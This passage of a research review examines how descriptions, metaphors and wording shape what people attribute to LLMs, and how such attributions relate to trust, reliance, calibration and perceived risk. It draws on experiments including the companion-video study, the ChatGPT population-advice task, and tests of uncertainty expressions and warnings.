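People also form opinions of LLMs from what others tell them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments on this. In the first, in November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or no video.

The three videos each lasted less than five minutes, had the same narrator and covered how LLMs learn from data, but each took a different one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained next-word prediction, and the tool video described uses of LLMs and gave tips. The companion video presented LLMs as social partners, and the narrator said that talking to one is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

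Participants then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). One item was "understanding how others are feeling", but none was about understanding a language or a subject. Factor analysis sorted the items into three groups, and a separate question asked how humanlike LLMs are:

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups combined |
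|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each. A description can therefore raise both at once, whereas in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, a humanlike style had no clear effect on perceived intelligence. But the emotional items also included having thoughts, intentions and beliefs, so the higher emotional rating doesn't necessarily mean that people thought LLMs feel more.

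The machine and tool videos didn't measurably lower ratings. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same experiment, reported overall averages of 2.80 for the machine group, 2.90 for the tool group, 2.89 for people who saw no video and 3.37 for the companion group. The difference between the machine and no-video groups has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the machine video could have lowered ratings slightly. Emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings could have dropped much lower.

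This is some evidence against Weizenbaum's and Searle's prediction that people stop attributing understanding to a program once they learn how it works. The machine video explained how an LLM uses context to choose among likely next words, yet people who watched it credited LLMs with as much reasoning and knowledge as people who watched no video. But five minutes may be too short to teach this, and the video never said that next-word prediction rules out thinking.

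The two papers report different sizes for the companion video's effect, even though they analyse the same ratings. The companion group's overall average is 3.37 in the earlier paper and 2.76 in the later one. Both papers gave equal weight to three groups of capacities, but the earlier one took its groups (body, heart and mind) from previous research. In the later one, physiological capacities, which almost everyone rated close to 1, make up a third of the average. This change in grouping alone reduced the video's overall effect from 0.51 points to 0.36. Only the later paper found a reliable difference in the video's effect across its three groups of capacities.

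Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who saw none). The companion group attributed the most to LLMs but trusted their output less than the tool group did (4.31 compared with 4.77).

### What people do with contradictory answers

In August 2025, the researchers ran a second experiment with 604 new participants, who saw the same videos or, as before, no video. They rated LLMs on ten of the 40 capacities. They also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, whether right or wrong, contradicted themselves. In one answer, Theta said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said the government had completely banned diving there.

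The companion video raised ratings again, by an amount not significantly different from the first experiment. But across all groups, average ratings on the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months between the experiments, even though LLMs had improved. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. A change in recruitment could also have lowered the average. The first experiment excluded people who said they knew more than the basics about AI, while the second excluded people who used LLMs more than twice a week, and frequent users tend to attribute more to AI.

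Participants who rated LLMs after working with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't yet used it, both in the companion group (5.41 compared with 5.83) and in the tool group (4.79 compared with 5.33). A careful reader could notice Theta's contradictions, but not the bad advice on country populations in Colombatto and colleagues' survey. Noticing the contradictions may have lowered people's opinion of LLMs, but the evidence is weak because there was no significant difference across the four groups as a whole.

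The videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But contradictions reduced agreement more among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with roughly 84% and 64% in the other three groups.

A description can therefore change how people use an LLM's answers without changing the capacities they attribute to it. People who have just learned that LLMs predict likely words may be less inclined to assume that a contradiction can be explained. This caution had little chance to improve accuracy here, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, and people got about 45% of the questions right with either kind. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is presumably a better sign of an error.

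### Belief or compliance?

People who watched the companion video may have been going along with its message without believing it. The narrator called LLMs "social and intelligent beings", and participants then had to write down one or two things they had learned before rating how capable LLMs are of "having intelligence". In the first experiment, the instructions also told everyone who had watched a video to base their ratings partly on "what you just learned in the video". Someone who disagreed with the video but followed these instructions would have given higher ratings than usual.

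The effect remained after the researchers removed the five capacities the video had mentioned, which is their main evidence that participants weren't simply repeating what they heard. But a cooperative participant can infer that a friend who truly cares must have feelings and thoughts, even if the narrator never mentions them. Compliance would also explain why physiological ratings didn't rise, since the video gave participants no reason to say that LLMs get hungry. Repeating the experiment with new participants doesn't rule this out, because they could comply just as readily.

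The small size of the effect is better evidence that people weren't just repeating what they had heard. After hearing that an LLM is like a friend who truly cares, the companion group rated its emotional capacities at only 2.15 out of 7. Most evidently rejected much of the message. The average doesn't show whether everyone moved slightly towards the message or a few people changed their views a lot.

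The companion group could have meant their ratings without relying on Theta more, because believing that an LLM cares about you is no reason to trust it on a topic like scuba diving in Jamaica.

If people are only complying with a description of an AI, its effect should weaken once they have used the AI themselves. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had 46 people read about Jackie, a Replika character, and then talk to it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie thinks and has a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it computes and has no mind or emotion. Afterwards, 12 of the 23 people in the first group chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 in the second. Some of the people who chose that description also agreed that Jackie was a sophisticated program.

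That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and so could the differences in ratings. Ratings for the capacity to feel rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second. Reliably detecting an effect of this size would take around 85 people per group, but this comparison included only 36 people. Participants also rated AI in general the first time and Jackie the second, so their answers could differ even if they hadn't changed their minds. The experiment does not show whether a description still matters after a real conversation.

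People may also respond to a chatbot as if it were human without judging that it is. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) measured the response as "mindless" anthropomorphism and the judgment as "mindful" anthropomorphism. Giving the chatbot a personality had no significant effect on mindful anthropomorphism. It was linked to mindless anthropomorphism overall, but the link was not significant when people who heard a logical appeal for money and people who heard an emotional one were analyzed separately. The analysis included fewer than 80 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on either measure.

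Repeating the companion experiment with a few changes would make it easier to tell belief from compliance. The instructions shouldn't mention what people learned, and participants should give both their own view and the answer they think the narrator would give. A month later, a different university could send them a survey about technology that doesn't mention the video. If the companion group still gave higher ratings, compliance would be an unlikely explanation.

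### The metaphors people choose

Nobody has to accept a researcher's description when they are asked for one of their own. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people in the United States for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 types. The table shows seven of these:

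| AI is like... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | 10% | no clear change |
| a brain | 10% | no clear change |
| a search engine | 9% | fell |
| an assistant | 8% | rose |
| a computer | 7% | fell |
| a teacher | 3% | rose |
| a friend | 2% | rose |

Cheng and colleagues measured how humanlike a metaphor is by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike. They scored warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words.

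Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34%, the warmth score rose by 41% and the competence score fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 34% rise could take the share of humanlike metaphors from 30% to about 40%. The warmth figure is harder to interpret because warmth scores run from −1 to 1, and when the starting score is close to zero, even a tiny change such as 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% rise.

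The scoring also gets some individual answers wrong. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm, "Like an imaginary friend" as cold, and an answer that described AI as a computer with "no understanding" as warm. Errors like these may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason to be cautious about small changes.

The fall in competence doesn't necessarily mean that people thought less of AI's abilities. The metaphors that became less common, such as computers and search engines, score highly on competence. Someone who switched from "search engine" to "assistant" would lower the competence score, even if they switched because they now thought AI could do more.

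People can use a humanlike metaphor for AI without attributing understanding to it. They may say "assistant" because companies sell AI products as assistants. The group differences also suggest that the two don't always go together. Older people in this study were more likely to choose humanlike metaphors, but in Elon's survey of people who use AI for companionship, younger people more often said that AI understands them. Asking people to explain their metaphor would help, since "AI is like a teacher" could mean that it understands the subject, that it understands the student, or just that it always has an answer.

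### The words researchers and companies use

Researchers have argued for decades about describing programs in mental terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. A programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands, which is what they were supposed to show. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as "G0034", and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something.

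Some of these words are now ordinary technical terms. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, traces "learn", as in machine learning, to a 1959 paper on programs that play checkers, and finds "predict" in 1990s work on sorting texts. Researchers can use both without implying that a machine thinks, but other people may misunderstand the words. NLP researchers don't agree that a language model has to understand something in order to predict it, though it is natural to assume that a person does.

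Companies freely use words like "understand", "reason" and "think" for AI, although these words are still controversial among researchers. Developers sell "reasoning models" that are supposed to think before they answer, and Replika's website advertises "the AI companion who cares". An unproven claim in a name can be good advertising for a company, even though colleagues may criticise a researcher for making the same mistake.

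Critics of this language don't always apply the same standard to humans. For example, Wilson cites a paper arguing that reasoning models can't really think because their accuracy collapses on very complex problems. People also fail when problems get too complex, but we don't conclude that people can't think.

Replacing every mental word wouldn't make our vocabulary neutral. On an ability-based account, "this LLM understands English" may be literally true, so a journalist who refuses to print it is taking a side on whether LLMs understand. Phrases that sound more technical can also mislead, as when people hear that an LLM "only predicts the next word" and conclude that it can't solve a new problem. Mental words are also convenient, just as it is convenient to say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen.

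Wilson therefore advises researchers who talk to journalists to explain what they mean by a word such as "reason", to use a non-mental word where one would be clearer, and to describe the test behind any claim. When a journalist says an LLM "thinks", Wilson recommends pointing out that this is shorthand, acknowledging that it comes naturally, and explaining what the technology can't do. This seems more useful than banning the word, which would leave people to guess why.

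There is little direct evidence on how much a single word matters. The companion video changed people's ratings, but its whole script differed from those of the other two videos. Petersen and Almor's comparison of "agent" with "instrument" was narrower, but it measured responsibility, not understanding. To test mental vocabulary, researchers could write a news story about an LLM that reads medical records and change only whether it "understands", "interprets" or "processes" them. Readers would rate how well the LLM understands medicine and how likely it is to notice an unusual combination of symptoms. If "understands" raised the first rating but not the second, the word would have changed how people talk about the LLM without changing what they expect it to do.

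## Measuring the consequences for trust and reliance

If a news story convinces someone that an LLM understands medicine, whether they benefit depends on whether they follow its advice and whether the advice is right. To study this, researchers have to distinguish stated trust (what people say about a system) from reliance (acting on its answers). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, and someone in a hurry may well choose to follow advice they don't trust. Neither trust nor reliance is good or bad in itself, so researchers also measure calibration, the match between how much people trust or credit a system and how well it performs.

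### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Questionnaires measure stated trust. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave medical questions to 404 people in the United States, some of whom could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. Those who could see the answers later rated their beliefs about the system, such as whether it seemed capable and honest, and their intention to use it.

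People's reports of their own behaviour are less dependable. Participants said they had used the sources linked in the AI's answers for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read the titles of the links and counted that as using the sources.

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people give the same answer as the AI, but people can also reach that answer on their own. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's answers gave the same answer 81% of the time, while those who never saw them did so 58% of the time. Not all of the 81% therefore reflects reliance.

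In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) avoid this problem by having people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Only questions on which the person and the AI disagree count towards reliance. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 jellybeans, sees the AI's estimate of 800 and changes their guess to 500, the weight is 100/400, or 0.25.

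Each disagreement can end in one of four ways:

| | Following the advice would help | Following the advice wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Person keeps their own answer** | Under-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Bo and colleagues divide the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell good advice from bad. But a high ratio isn't always desirable. Someone who follows 10% of the good advice and 2% of the bad has a ratio of 5, but misses most of the benefit of the AI's advice. Researchers should therefore report both shares alongside the ratio.

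### Advice that people believed came from ChatGPT

Colombatto and colleagues used the same two-stage design with the 410 people whose ratings of ChatGPT's mind were described earlier. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The choices actually came from one of ten people who had done the task before, which let the researchers control the advice.

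People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. Among people who attributed almost no experience to it, each additional 10 points of intelligence was associated with switching to ChatGPT's answer in about 3 percentage points more of the cases where they disagreed (regression coefficient 0.31, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.46). People who attributed more experience to it took slightly less advice, but this result is much less certain (coefficient −1.04, interval −2.04 to −0.04). That coefficient applies to someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, and the drop should be smaller for someone who gave a more typical rating.

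The researchers also asked about trust at the end of the experiment. The correlations for stated trust and for consciousness were:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust in ChatGPT on this task and taking its advice | 0.58 |
| Trust in ChatGPT in general and taking its advice | 0.41 |
| Consciousness rating and trust in general | 0.25 |
| Consciousness rating and trust on this task | 0.11 |
| Consciousness rating and taking advice | −0.10 |

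People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't take its advice more. The small negative correlation between attributing consciousness and taking advice could be due to chance, but the data are strong evidence against a positive one. Asking only about trust would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people more willing to follow its advice.

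Trust on the task was the best predictor of advice-taking in this table, but it accounted for only about a third of the variation. Even that may be an overestimate, because people answered the trust questionnaire after the task and could judge how much they trusted ChatGPT by how often they had just switched.

The researchers didn't ask participants to rate understanding. They also didn't experimentally vary how much intelligence participants attributed to ChatGPT, so the link with advice-taking may not be causal. Someone who doubts their own knowledge of geography might both think highly of ChatGPT and readily switch answers.

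Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They add that emotions could matter more for advice on relationships or mental health. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 115 people talked to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (roughly, grasping what someone feels) all predicted trust. Discussing personal topics such as relationship advice also made the chatbots seem more humanlike and made people feel more connected to them. But these were ratings, and the experiment on populations shows that ratings of trust can change without a change in reliance.

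### What the advice was worth

The population task shows that people can rely heavily on advice without becoming more accurate. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. They disagreed with it on 38.6% of the questions and switched on 58.3% of those. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, an improvement so small that it could easily be chance.

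Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. This is enough to work out what happened in an average set of 40 questions:

| | Questions out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 25.1 |
| Disagreed with the advice | 15.4 |
| Disagreed, and the advice was right | 7.7 |
| Disagreed, and the advice was wrong | 7.8 |
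| Switched to a right answer | 4.6 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 4.4 |
| Right after the advice | 25.2 |

People followed about 60% of the good advice (4.6 of 7.7) and 57% of the bad (4.4 of 7.8), a ratio of about 1.05, so they could barely tell the two apart. By switching nine answers, people gained about a seventh of one correct answer.

If people had switched only when the advice was right, they would have had 32.8 correct answers, or 82%. The advice therefore contained a lot of useful information, but people had no way to tell when it was right. Changing how often they switched wouldn't have helped, because when an adviser is exactly as good as the person, following every piece of advice, following none or tossing a coin to decide gives the same expected score.

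Participants also didn't become more cautious. They changed their answers in 57% of disagreements in the first half of the task and 60% in the second, and those who got better advice were no more willing to take it. Since they never learned the right answers, they had little reason to change their behavior. People who use a chatbot to look up things they don't know often don't learn whether its answers were right either.

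### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison of what people think an LLM knows with what it gets right. In the first experiment, 122 people each read an LLM's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the LLM's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants couldn't see this confidence.

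They measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the gap between the estimates and the LLM's accuracy. Calculating it involves sorting the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, finding the gap between the average estimate and the share of right answers in each band, and averaging those gaps, with more weight given to bands that contain more estimates. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

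A person can be well calibrated but bad at discriminating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If an LLM is right 60% of the time, someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to avoid. Someone who gives all the right answers 99% and all the wrong ones 90% discriminates perfectly, but will probably act on the wrong ones anyway.

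Participants did badly on both. They generally thought that the answers were more accurate than they were, and their discrimination was only a little better than chance:

| LLM | Discrimination by the LLM's own confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The LLM's internal probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but its explanations conveyed little of this. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not measurably better at this either, although self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise.

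Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the LLM had low confidence, so it got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected it to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would look overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the selection contained plenty of both. Participants also judged only whether answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether long explanations make people think that an LLM *understands* the subject.

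### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything they might ask it, so people judge from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people do this. Their participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task, including law and arithmetic.

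For most random pairs of questions, seeing an LLM's answer to one changed nobody's mind about whether it could answer the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little bearing on whether an LLM can add. When people did change their minds, the changes were fairly predictable, and a language model trained on their judgments could forecast which pairs would have an effect. The model predicted changes more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

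An invented example, based on one in the paper, shows how sensible generalizations can make a better LLM perform worse. One LLM can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the second solve a hard calculus problem, the user trusts it with all three subjects. If the user has 100 questions in each subject, the weaker LLM answers only the arithmetic questions and gets all 100 right, while the stronger one answers all 300 and gets 200 right.

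Whether the stronger LLM is worse for the user depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a quiz, 200 right answers are better than 100. But if each wrong answer could make a bridge collapse, the user would be better off with the LLM whose limits they know.

Vafa and colleagues found the same dependence when they compared eight real LLMs, all now old, with their model of human expectations. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on an LLM whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. For users who required 99%, it came last because people had become too sure of it. But every LLM did poorly in that case, with scores from 0.379 to 0.392, and this matters more than how they ranked.

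Expectations like these work well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, and someone who fails at long division probably can't do either. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT. They measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

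Participants, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse as the problems became harder for humans, though their predictions fell only about half as steeply as they did for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. They seem to have known that ChatGPT differs from a person, but they didn't allow for the difference enough.

The same tendency appears outside mathematics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted an AI's choices in a series of decisions, and their average predictions were closer to human choices than to the AI's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

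A person who says that an LLM "understands mathematics" may mean that it has solved the problems they have seen, or may be predicting that it will also solve easier ones. The prediction is the part that can mislead them. Researchers could tell which they mean by asking them to list the further problems they would now trust the LLM to solve.

### Crediting AI with too little

People can also rely on AI too little. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* gives the example of learners who ignore useful feedback from a language app because they are too sceptical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the corresponding error in attribution, which is to dismiss a capacity because the system doesn't show it in a recognisably human way, or because the system fails a standard that humans would also fail. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this error anthropodenial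 when people make it about animals. A child who misunderstands a test's wording may still have the ability it was meant to measure, and an LLM can likewise fail because of how a question is formatted.

Under-reliance can look exactly like over-reliance, as numbers from the population task illustrate. Suppose ChatGPT had really supplied the advice and was right 95% of the time, while participants were still right 62.7% of the time alone. If their mistakes were unrelated to ChatGPT's, they would again disagree with it on 38.6% of the questions. They would reach about 82% accuracy by switching on 58.3% of those, whether or not the advice was right, but 95% by always switching. The rates of disagreement and reliance are the same as in the real experiment, so we can tell that people should have relied on the advice more only if we know how good it was.

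In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed that a good chatbot can lose users by making mistakes that a person wouldn't make. They gave 905 current or expecting parents examples of mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Every answer was useless, but only some were mistakes that a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is useless but understandable, whereas advice on the best brand of baby food is strange.

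Parents who saw the strange mistakes lost more trust in Dewey than those who saw the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it. Dewey's strange answers didn't mean that the rest were bad, whereas a human adviser who answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food would deserve to lose clients. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

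An opinion of AI can also be wrong because it is out of date. AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026, so someone who still believes chatbots are hopeless at mathematics is wrong about what AI can do. If they reject a correct solution because of that belief, they make a mistake, just as they would by accepting a wrong one. They may still be right that the system doesn't *understand* mathematics, depending on the account of understanding. On a model-based account, for instance, they could deny that it understands and still use its answers, as people do with a calculator.

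Experiments can easily miss this kind of error. Kim and colleagues chose questions so that the AI got half of them wrong, and the advice in the population task was wrong on more than a third. Such high error rates are reasonable for studying how people handle mistakes, but they make distrust look wiser than it would be with a system that is nearly always right. An experiment on reliance should therefore include at least one condition in which the AI is as accurate as the systems people currently use.

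### Having the AI say that it isn't sure

An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to have an LLM express its uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, some people saw the AI's answers as they were, and others saw half of them begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers inserted these phrases at random, so they were no guide to which answers were wrong. The table shows how often each group was right:

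| | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without expressions of uncertainty | 64% | 89% | 33% |

People who saw the first-person phrases agreed with the AI less often (75% compared with 81%) and were right 73% of the time. This almost made up for the harm from having access to the AI, but on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who never saw its answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

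The benefit of expressing uncertainty depends on how often the AI is wrong. Among people who saw first-person phrases, an expression of uncertainty raised their accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. At these rates, expressing uncertainty at random would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to establish an exact threshold, but they show why an LLM should express uncertainty mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

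In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the LLM's confidence. People saw explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers then analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the LLM's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

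But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if one has a better answer, and most of these people knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and reported doing so more often when the AI's answers expressed uncertainty. This may be why a similar remedy improved their answers.

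It also requires an LLM that can identify when it is likely to fail. The internal probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study indicated this fairly well, but LLMs seem to be worse at predicting their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

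Marking the doubtful parts of an answer has produced mixed results. Bo and colleagues tried three remedies, and highlighting words to which the LLM had assigned a low probability had the least effect on reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer led people to check less themselves, perhaps because they felt that the AI had already checked for them.

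### Warnings, sources and less human-like wording

A standing warning is easy to add. Bo and colleagues tested one by ending each piece of advice with a reminder to verify it. They compared this with highlighting and with advice that implied its answer but left people to work it out. About 100 people received each version, and about 100 others received ordinary advice. Everyone answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars.

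On the logic questions, the warning was the only remedy that clearly improved people's ability to follow good advice and ignore bad. It had no such effect on the jar questions. Implied answers made people better at resisting bad advice on both tasks, but people took longer and, by one measure, also ignored good advice on the jar questions. Each task had only two questions, so the warning may have worked because of something peculiar to the two logic questions. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so their confidence was a poor sign that a remedy had worked.

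*The Transparency Trap* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that disclaimers don't work even on sophisticated users. Its evidence is self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people. The study didn't check whether they had read the disclaimers, which matters because a warning that people ignore needs a different fix from one that they read and reject. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, which a ten-minute experiment can't show.

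Sources give people something to check the answer against. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer, and people who never open the links won't notice this.

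The remaining remedy is to make AI seem less like a person, so that people stop expecting it to have a person's pattern of strengths. Dreyfuss and Raux tested it with 117 people, who repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should do a mathematics problem and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The success rates were:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that people find easy | 78% | 66% |
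| Problems that people find hard | 23% | 66% |

After 60 rounds, participants chose whether humans or the AI would do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, and the instructions described it in the active voice. For the other half, it was a nameless "black box" described in the passive voice.

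With the humanlike version, 34% of people gave the AI every problem, including those humans were better at. With the black box, only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The expected score was about 13.2 correct answers out of 20 for giving the AI every problem and 14.4 for the best policy, so this mistake lowered the expected score only modestly. The experiment was small and changed the name, the typing effect and the wording together, so it can't show that changing the wording alone would have helped.

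Other evidence suggests that wording alone has little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people several pages of articles that either did or didn't describe AI in humanlike terms, and found no substantial difference in their views of AI. However, they didn't measure reliance, and their participants read about AI without using it.

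A remedy can evidently change how much people rely on an AI without changing what they think of it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person expressions of uncertainty made people agree with the AI less and want to use it less, but barely changed their ratings of its trustworthiness and humanlikeness. To test whether attributions of understanding affect reliance, researchers could ask people how well an AI understands a subject, tell a random half of them how often it actually succeeds on several kinds of question in that subject, and then offer everyone its advice. If the success rates improved people's choices but didn't change their ratings of its understanding, people would have learned when to rely on the AI without having to decide whether it understands.

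## Measuring the consequences for risk perception and policy

Someone who thinks an LLM understands chemistry might trust it with their homework and also worry that it could help a criminal make poison. Attributing understanding to AI can therefore affect whether people rely on it, how dangerous they think it is, and which laws they want. Most research on these effects is about attributions of sentience or autonomy, and very little is about understanding.

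### How an attribution could change perceived risk

An attribution could raise or lower perceived risk, depending on what people attribute:

| An AI that seems... | may seem... | Evidence from surveys | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| highly capable | more dangerous | Weak | Little that isolates ability |
| to have its own goals | more dangerous | Little | Small but repeated effect |
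| to have feelings or to care | safer, or less predictable | Many people say more dangerous | Inconsistent |
| only to predict text | harmless | None | None that tests it directly |

One attribution can also have two opposite effects on perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI that supports decisions such as financial investments, distinguishes a direct effect of human likeness on perceived risk from an effect through trust. An investor might find a humanlike chatbot unpredictable, which would make it seem riskier, but also trustworthy, which would make it seem safer. If the two effects were equally large, a researcher who measured only the total would find no effect.

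The survey evidence linking perceived ability to perceived risk is weak because it comes mainly from a trend. In AIMS, ratings of how well AI thinks analytically rose between 2021 and 2023, as did the share of people who agreed that AI may harm future generations, from 69% to 75%. But ChatGPT came out in between, and the publicity could have raised both. In addition, people with higher AI literacy scores thought AI was more capable but feared it slightly less.

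### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

The best experiments concern goals and feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) gave 2,702 US adults a description of Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time, and once stopped doing maths to read about wind. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. Other participants read that Corion lacked one or both of these capacities.

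Participants then rated whether AI in general may be harmful and whether they supported bans on advanced AI, including one on AI-enhanced humans:

| Description of Corion | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (three experiments) | Rose each time | No clear change |
| Sentient (three experiments) | Rose once, then no clear change twice | Rose, fell, then no clear change |

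The sentient version made people attribute far more mind to Corion. In the second experiment, it raised their ratings of Corion's capacities to think and feel by about 45 points out of 100. Perceived harm did not rise every time, which suggests that attributing a mind to AI is not enough to make it frightening.

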